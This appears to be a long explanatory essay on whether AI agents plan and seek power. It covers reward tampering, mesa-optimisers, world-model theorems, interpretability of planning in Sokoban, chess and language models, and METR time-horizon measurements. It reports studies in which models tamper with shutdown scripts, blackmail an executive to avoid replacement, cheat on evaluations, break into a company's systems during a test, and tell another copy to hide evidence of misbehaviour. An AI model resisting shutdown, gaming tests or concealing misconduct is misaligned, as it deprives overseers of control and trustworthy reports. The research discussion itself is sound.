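6. **A sufficiently advanced agent will probably defeat people who try to stop it, if it is possible to win.**

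If the first four premises hold, the agent will conclude that its reward comes from the counter. If the last two also hold, it can probably control the counter and keep people from restoring the original arrangement. It may then keep gaining by making its control more secure, which takes resources. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for energy, leaving none for things like growing food. Cohen and colleagues write in The Decoder, a technology site, that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

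The third premise is probably the most open to dispute. It assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about what produces its reward and plans to get more of it. Reinforcement learning can also leave a system with habits, or with goals unrelated to reward. As *The Veto Variable* notes, Turner himself has argued that reward is not what trained policies optimise. The workshop's production card, for instance, came out of a search for higher output, but a clerk who follows it has no reason to touch the counter.

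The argument fits systems like MuZero better, since MuZero learns to predict reward and searches for moves that lead to more of it. But no move in MuZero's games changes how it receives the score, so the fifth premise fails. The argument applies only if the agent plans for reward and can reach the source of that reward from within its environment.

Whether a planning agent seeks power also depends on its design. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, analyses when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward and how designers might remove that incentive. Cohen and colleagues also discuss several remedies, including myopic agents, which have very short horizons, but they have concerns about each.

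### Catastrophe without a power-seeking planner

Some researchers argue that humanity could also lose control without any AI system planning to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how AI could gradually replace people as workers, officials and producers of culture. Governments and companies respond to people's needs partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If they came to depend on AI instead, people could slowly lose influence, even if every system did what its operator asked. A small group could also seize power with the help of a recommender that never acted on its own.

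If these arguments are right, serious risks would remain even if Thorstad and Gallow were right about instrumental convergence. Those risks would call for different precautions, because even an off switch that works perfectly doesn't help much if the people who control it gain from leaving the system on.

### Tests of self-preservation

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Palisade Research, tested whether existing models resist shutdown. Each model worked through a series of simple tasks and, partway through, received a warning that its computer would shut down before it finished. It could prevent this by tampering with the shutdown program. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes did so even when instructed not to interfere. In some versions of the test, the rate was as high as 97%.

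Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had examined an earlier version of the test. They suspected that the models were confused about whether finishing the tasks or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting altogether. Palisade's later experiments confirmed that the wording made a large difference. But some models continued to resist despite clear instructions, so ambiguity doesn't explain all the results.

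A model that resists shutdown to finish its tasks is doing what instrumental convergence predicts, just as the workshop planner changes the locks only to make more units. However, the model could also be resisting out of habit. Training rewards models for completing tasks despite obstacles, and a model may treat the shutdown program as one more obstacle without predicting what would follow. One way to tell these apart would be to vary how much unfinished work the shutdown would interrupt. A planner should stop resisting once it has no tasks left, while a habit of removing obstacles might persist.

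In another 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. In the emails, the model found that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so in about 80%. The researchers had designed the scenario to make blackmail an obvious way out, and a model might have recognised it as a test or fiction. In a separate version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. This counts against the idea that it was just acting out a fiction or responding to a test, though what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

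Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*, also from 2025. They compared it to studies in the 1960s and 1970s that claimed to have taught apes language, and warned against relying on striking anecdotes, omitting proper controls and reading human motives into behaviour. The tests show that some models will act to prevent their own shutdown under certain conditions, but not that the models predicted the consequences of a shutdown and found a plan to avoid them. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown internally as a bad outcome.

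## Can training produce a planner that nobody designed?

DeepMind's programmers wrote MuZero's search, but most AI systems have no such component. Developers choose a neural network's layout, its training data and a way of scoring its output. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does, until it scores well. Nobody writes the method the network uses to score well. That method might be a large collection of habits, or include a search over possible plans. A learned planner is a network that plans internally because training favoured planning.

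Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the standard version of this idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that rate highly by an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser.

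The definition of a mesa-optimiser concerns what happens inside a system rather than what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because only its designer searched for a good way to do that. Carlsmith defines planning more loosely, so a network could be a planning agent in his sense without being a mesa-optimiser.

### Why training might favour search

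The clerk who follows a production card does as well as the workshop planner until something changes. Suppose training has to prepare a clerk for a thousand workshops with different machines, delivery times and deadlines. It could produce a thousand cards, or one method for working out what to do in any workshop. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training is more likely to favor the method as the situations become more varied.

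They illustrate this with a simple model. Optimisation is measurable in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits whenever the network runs, and it divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then receives:

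(P − f(x))/N + x

The search counts in full every time, because it works on whatever situation the network is in. To see the effect, suppose that P is 100 and that a search of strength x costs x² bits to build:

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with the best search | Strength of that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 26 | 2 |
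| 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

In a model by Hubinger and colleagues, search hardly helps when a system faces only one kind of situation. When it faces 20, training works best if it puts all its resources into search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications. For example, it treats situations as separate, but real ones overlap, so a habit that works in one often works in many others.

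The other main argument is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Listing every turn in a long maze takes more space than describing a general method for solving mazes, so training might find the general method even if it used only one maze. Predicting people may also favour planning, because people plan. A network that can represent someone else's reasoning about reaching a goal might reuse the same machinery for its own choices.

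The same paper gives several reasons why training might produce habits instead:

- Some tasks are too simple to need search. A short set of rules is enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe.
- Search takes time whenever the network runs. Training that penalises slow answers favours responses worked out in advance.
- Training improves a network in small steps. If half a search algorithm is no better than none, training may never reach a complete one.
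- In 2019 developers spent far more computing power on training a network than on running it. Hubinger and colleagues thought that this generally favoured a network of finely tuned heuristics, or rules of thumb.

Reasoning models have since weakened the last point. They compute much more before answering, and they can write down intermediate results and return to them, which, according to the paper, makes internal search easier to learn.

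### Yudkowsky and Soares on "wanting"

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training AI systems to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online material for their book, they use "wanting" to mean reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes, including by anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, whether or not the system has feelings.

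A driver who memorises instructions such as "sharp left at the gas station" learns new journeys much more slowly than one who learns the street map and can plot a route between any two points. *The Road to Wanting* uses this comparison to argue that evolution repeatedly produced the second approach because it works against a wider range of obstacles.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a digger wasp, which leaves a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she inspects the inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. She did this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to learn after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows what happened in either wasp's brain. The more flexible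 wasp may just have had a better rule about when to skip a step.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a little planning helps, so training could build a search algorithm gradually. If half the algorithm were useless, training might never build the whole. They argue that the mouse's brain, which is more flexible than a spider's, would not have evolved if the added flexibility gave no benefit, because the brain takes energy to run.

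However, Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and that this favours compact designs. Training sets a network's weights directly, so it lacks this particular pressure towards a general method. The history of animal brains shows that blind selection can produce planners, but it is weaker evidence that training usually will.

A learned planner might also have a different objective from the one its developers rewarded, just as the agent trained to open chests learned to collect keys. A forum post, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argues that a system that pursues a target through many obstacles must behave as if it wants something, but not necessarily that target.

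### Would a capable agent have to maximise expected utility?

Another argument tries to predict how advanced AI will behave without asking how training works. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It will pay a penny for each of three trades and end up with the apple it started with, three pence poorer. A capable agent would avoid sure losses like this, the argument goes, and so its preferences must satisfy certain axioms:

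- **Completeness:** it can compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when it is low enough.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of receiving C instead.

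A mathematical theorem then shows that any agent whose preferences satisfy all four will behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects each part of this argument. First, nobody has shown that violating continuity leads to a sure loss. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10%, 0.01% or smaller. This may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss, because the penny buys a lower risk.

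Bales also doubts that a capable agent would remove every inconsistency from its preferences. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of cycle as the fruit trades. An inconsistency does harm only if someone knows about it and can exploit it, and fraudsters usually lie to their victims instead of looking for inconsistencies in their preferences. Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that could be better spent on, for example, understanding financial markets.

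His most damaging objection is that the conclusion does not help predict what an agent will do. Any behaviour, even a bottle cap's, maximises expected utility for some utility function, because we can always choose a function that assigns a positive value to exactly the actions taken and zero to everything else.

Bales thinks a weaker version of the argument survives. Pressure to be competent may push systems some way towards consistent preferences, especially in situations they often meet. We would also need to know what sort of goals they have to predict anything useful. If an AI valued every chess win, without limit on when, where or how many, we could infer quite a lot, including that it would have a reason to acquire resources. Even then, the argument would describe only the system's behaviour, not whether it searched internally.

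### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something more definite about one component of a planner. They show that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They make no assumptions about the agent's training, architecture or rationality, but they do make these:

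- **The environment.** It has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. There are at least two actions, the probabilities of moving between states never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- **The goals.** Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, may either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the largest number of sub-goals in any of its sequences.
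- **The agent's competence.** For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed 90% of the time, this one succeeds at least 72% of the time.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a switch starts a machine. We give the agent a goal that it meets if it raises a flag and the machine then starts in at most 30 of 100 attempts, or if it lowers the flag and the machine then starts in more than 30. If the machine starts about half the time, a competent agent will lower the flag. We then repeat the test with thresholds of 31, 32 and so on. The agent will begin to raise the flag at a threshold of about 50, which tells us that the probability is about 50%.

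If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the extracted estimate is at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of one half, the error in a perfect agent's model is at most 0.1 at a goal depth of 51 and at most 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same limit of 0.1 at a depth of 501. Even an agent that often fails at long goals therefore needs an accurate model.

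For a rare event with a probability of 1%, however, a perfect agent at a depth of 51 may be off by 2 percentage points, so its choices might not distinguish the event from one that never happens.

Richens and colleagues also consider myopic agents, which care only about the state that immediately follows their next action. They prove that nobody can work out the transition probabilities from a myopic agent's choices, even if every choice is perfect. Such an agent doesn't need to learn a world model, though it may have one.

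The researchers tested their method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's standard of competence. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must have learned a world model. But their theorem doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe, which include most real ones. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes anything permanent, such as the agent being switched off for good. And the model need only cover the environment in which the agent is competent, so a program could meet the theorem's standard of competence for every goal on a Go board without modeling the computer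 it runs on.

### Why a world model is not enough

A world model is only one part of a planner. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, a clerk might have a file of production cards, one for every goal and every situation. An observer could work out from the cards how much each machine produces, but the clerk only looks up the right card.

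For any realistic environment, the file would be impossibly large. This makes it more plausible that a capable network computes its answers in some general way, as the simplicity argument suggests, but does not prove it. Researchers have started to look inside networks to find out whether they resemble the clerk or the planner.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The clearest evidence of a learned planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a type of network that learns the game by model-free reinforcement learning and performs several rounds of computation before each move. It rivals MuZero at Sokoban, although nobody gave it a world model or a search algorithm.

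Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside such a network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The predictions were far more accurate when the probes used the network's internal activity than when they used the board alone, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

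The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network appeared to plan a short route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation, the plan matched the player's later moves more closely.

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the plan changed what the player did. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route as the plan. When they did this in the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random alterations of the same size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

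Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the algorithm in another DRC network. The network stores its plan in 59 channels, each a grid of numbers with one value per square. Most of these channels represent movement in a single direction. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

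The network builds its plan from both ends, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Connections between the channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it so another can replace it. The researchers used this knowledge to strengthen the path-extending connections by 40%. The network then solved a 40-by-40 board, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

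An earlier paper from the same group, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that such a plan predicts the player's actions about 50 steps ahead. The player sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute, and training rewards this.

Training can therefore produce a planner that nobody programmed. But Sokoban is unusually well suited to learning to plan, because its rules are fixed, hasty moves can lead to dead ends, and its board matches the grid inside the network. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more standard type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

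### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network also plays well without the search, choosing each move in one pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, tested whether the network takes later moves into account during that pass.

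The researchers chose chess puzzles that had a single winning line and that the network solved correctly. They altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece. They then copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered position into the original, and measured how much this lowered the odds of the right move. The effect was unusually large for squares where later moves would land. Blocking the connection that carries information from the square of the player's next move back to that of the present move also lowered the odds considerably. Probes could read the player's next move from the network's activity before the network had made the present one.

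Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network follows a single line of play, but not whether it compares several, as a search would have to do. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers more than one line and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. Leela's network is also less independent of human design than the Sokoban players, because it was trained to imitate an existing planner by matching the move preferences of an explicit search.

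The network sometimes computes the right move but outputs a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move each of the network's 15 layers would have produced. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The network solved another 23,601 puzzles that met the same criteria. The look-ahead worked normally in the failed puzzles, and in 97% of them, the part of the network that estimates who will win rated the right move higher than the one the network played.

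Most of the missed solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the last layers tended to replace them with safer, quieter moves. When the researchers counteracted this preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. The network is therefore both a planner and a bundle of heuristics, and the heuristics sometimes override the planning. Finding a planning algorithm inside a network is thus not enough to predict how the network will behave, and a network may be able to solve problems that it appears to fail.

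### Planning a word ahead

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To end a line with a rhyme, a model could improvise until the last word or choose the rhyme early and write towards it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote a line ending in "rabbit", and it had represented that word internally before reaching the end of the line. When the researchers altered the representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

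*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses that result to define planning inside a language model. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write both that word and earlier words that fit. Predicting the later word with a probe isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that counts in twos, and counting in twos requires no planning.

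Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model must already represent the noun when it chooses "an" over "a". The largest model, with 14 billion weights, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the internal features for "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely. Strengthening such features in models that had wrongly chosen "a" made "an" more likely.

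Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning over longer distances. The larger models completed more than half of 985 couplets with a correct rhyme and often identified the rhyme early, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. Planning increased with size among these models, so systems with far more than 14 billion weights may well plan further ahead.

Researchers care about hidden planning partly because nobody can monitor it by reading a model's written reasoning. It is difficult to find, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes internal activity that lets a probe predict a future word from activity that causes the model's output. Even a model with the second kind of activity is planning its own text. Choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next doesn't involve predicting what a reader will do, so it is very different from the planning that Carlsmith worries about.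 Models can also plan openly in written reasoning, which doesn't depend on these hidden mechanisms.

### Good predictions from a bad map

Other work shows that a network can perform well without a coherent world model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. It nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its answers contained roads that don't exist. Its directions also became much less reliable when the researchers forced it to take detours.

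Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They give a trained network a small amount of data on a new task and examine how it extrapolates. For example, a network that had learned Newton's laws from planetary orbits should extrapolate in line with the forces those laws imply. The networks they trained predicted orbits well but did not extrapolate this way, and behaved more as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for each task. In tests that also covered the board game Othello, networks whose extrapolations fitted the true model better did better at new tasks that depended on it.

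These findings are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that can achieve many different goals over many steps. The taxi network had learned only to continue typical journeys. An agent that could reach any address from any other, whatever the detours, would need an accurate map. Accuracy at predicting the next step is therefore poor evidence of a world model, much weaker than success at many long and unfamiliar tasks. Even that success would not show whether the agent searches with its model or, like the clerk, uses answers worked out in advance during training.

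## How closely do the systems of 2026 fit the description?

The leading AI systems of 2026 are language-model agents with broad knowledge of the world, including AI. They can write a plan, carry it out and revise it when something goes wrong. It is much less clear whether they choose actions by comparing predicted outcomes, or whether they keep the same objective from one task to the next.

### How a language-model agent plans

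Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why customers can't pay on her website. A program called a harness, or scaffold, gives the language model her request and a list of tools, such as reading files or running code. The model writes some reasoning, perhaps listing three possible causes and deciding to check the payment settings first, and then writes a request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model rereads the whole text before writing its next step. If the payment settings are correct, it moves on to the second cause. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on time or text.

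V-JEPA 2's robot arm also replans after every step, but before each one it predicts the results of hundreds of possible movements. A language-model agent often considers only a few options in words, tries one and sees what happens. This works well in programming, where running a test is usually easier than predicting its result and most changes are easy to undo. It works badly when mistakes are permanent, as with the workshop planner's two lost days.

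Developers can add more search through the harness. It can generate several complete plans, use a model to score them and continue with the best one, or return to an earlier point when an approach fails. It can also test a plan in a simulator before acting. In the study of regulatory loopholes by Liu and colleagues, a second language model served as the simulator, predicting what each strategy would lead to. A system with these additions fits the definition of a planning agent fairly clearly, even if the language model alone does not.

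People can read a model's written reasoning, so it matters how much of the planning takes place there. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests OpenAI's leading model without letting it write any reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). Astra then succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though the true length could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. With written reasoning, the best models can do tasks that take people many hours, though this was measured on different tasks. Long plans therefore still seem to depend on text that people can monitor. But the length of task that models can do without written reasoning is growing faster than expected. With data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that it would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

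### Model and search in an unfamiliar game

A language model's knowledge covers far more of the world than MuZero's does. The model can predict what is likely to happen if a shop raises its prices or an employee ignores an email. However, a network can make good predictions from an inaccurate internal map, as the one trained on New York taxi rides did, so its performance in an unfamiliar environment is a better test of its knowledge.

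ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts agents in games they have not seen before. An agent has to explore to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to manage the text that the model sees. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models.

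Both scores are good evidence that an agent can work out how a small, new environment behaves and use this to reach a goal. The foundation published them on the same day for the same model, so the 37-point gap comes from the harness. Astra was apparently limited in part by how well it kept track of what it had already learned. The scores don't measure how much the agent compared predicted outcomes and how much it relied on trial and error. The games also contain no customers, officials or rivals, whose behaviour is much harder to predict.

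### How long a task can they complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete. This is different from the horizon of an objective, which is how far into the future outcomes still count toward it. An agent could have a time horizon of 12 hours and an objective that covers nothing beyond the present task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. One can write the curve as:

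p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper attributed the gains mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use, all of which an agent needs to carry out a long plan. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

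A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the work takes people, and agents usually finish much faster. METR's tasks require little background knowledge and its human testers were new to them, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for 12 hours. METR also wants tasks that nobody could easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. A set of a thousand one-hour problems therefore doesn't count as a thousand-hour task.

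In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a graph requiring only 50% success shows little about reliability. By the formula, if h is 12 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time at three-hour tasks, but 95% of the time only at tasks of about 38 minutes. METR replies that measuring the 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

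### Why the latest time horizons are unreliable

The best agents now fail too few of METR's tasks to be measured precisely. METR estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, so it needs enough tasks that the agent usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's 95% confidence interval for it runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

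Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model that it had tested with the same harness. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
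| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these results robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the time horizons to allow for this. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. However, the analysis could not test whether METR used stronger testers on harder tasks, which could bias the results.

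Even if time horizons double at a reliable rate, each doubling can represent a different amount of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Extending an agent's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

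### From benchmark tasks to real work

METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes planning difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. A planner in business or politics would constantly face other agents, limited resources and penalties for mistakes.

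Results from real work are less impressive, but they show rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run trained models.

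Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show METR's graph and the forecasts based on it greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predict. His comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as a measure of real work, but a success rate that doubles in seven months still shows clear progress.

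METR updated its measurements in November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which may explain why models' judgement lags behind their coding.

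People still direct most of the work at the companies that use these agents most. METR spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic and found that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. But much of the gain came from researchers who used AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

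### What are the agents trying to achieve?

A language-model agent usually gets its objective from its instructions, and the objective may last only as long as the task. Such an objective is enough for Carlsmith's definition, which allows a system to have no objective until someone gives it a task. But an agent may also pursue results that its training rewarded, even when they conflict with what the user asked for.

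GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on tasks by extracting hidden information about how they would be scored instead of solving them as intended. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to get the answers.

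An agent that plans for a high score has a reason to find out how a test is scored, because knowing this helps with almost any test. Training could also have made finding out a habit by rewarding it often enough. Either way, the behaviour shows that agents pursue a result their developers did not intend, but it does not show that they have a goal that lasts beyond the evaluation.

Strategic awareness is easier to establish. Leading language models can discuss in detail what would happen if they gained computing power or resisted shutdown, which is roughly what Carlsmith's check requires. METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the model reasoned about the evaluation. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Such knowledge therefore affects what an agent does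 at least some of the time.

METR was still somewhat reassured overall, because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI's monitoring caught it. It would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had a contractual right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### A hot mess?

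The argument for power-seeking assumes that an agent pursues its objective consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, ask whether AI failures look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess" of actions that serve no goal at all. They run the same model on the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

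error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from run to run. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

In programming tasks, a unit test checks whether a piece of code works. Hägele and colleagues score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and measure the squared distance from 1. For a single test, this gives:

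| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A model with a high share from variance may rarely fail. In this simple case, the share equals the success rate, so a model that almost always passes the test has a very high share.

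The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge (the GPQA and MMLU benchmarks), real programming problems (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

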